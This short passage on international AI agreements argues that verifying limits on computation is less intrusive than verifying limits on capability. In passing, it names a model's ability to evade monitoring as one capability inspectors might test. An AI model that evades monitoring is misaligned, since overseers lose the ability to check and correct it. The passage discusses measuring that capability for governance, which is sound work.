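Verifying a limit on capability would be more intrusive than verifying a limit on computation. An inspector might be able to confirm how long a group of chips had been running without learning what was on them. To measure a model's loss or its ability to evade monitoring, inspectors would have to run it on text and tests that the developer had never seen. Each government would in effect let its rival's experts examine its most valuable AI systems. An international agreement is therefore more likely to begin with a limit on computation, even though computation is a poorer measure of a jump in capability.
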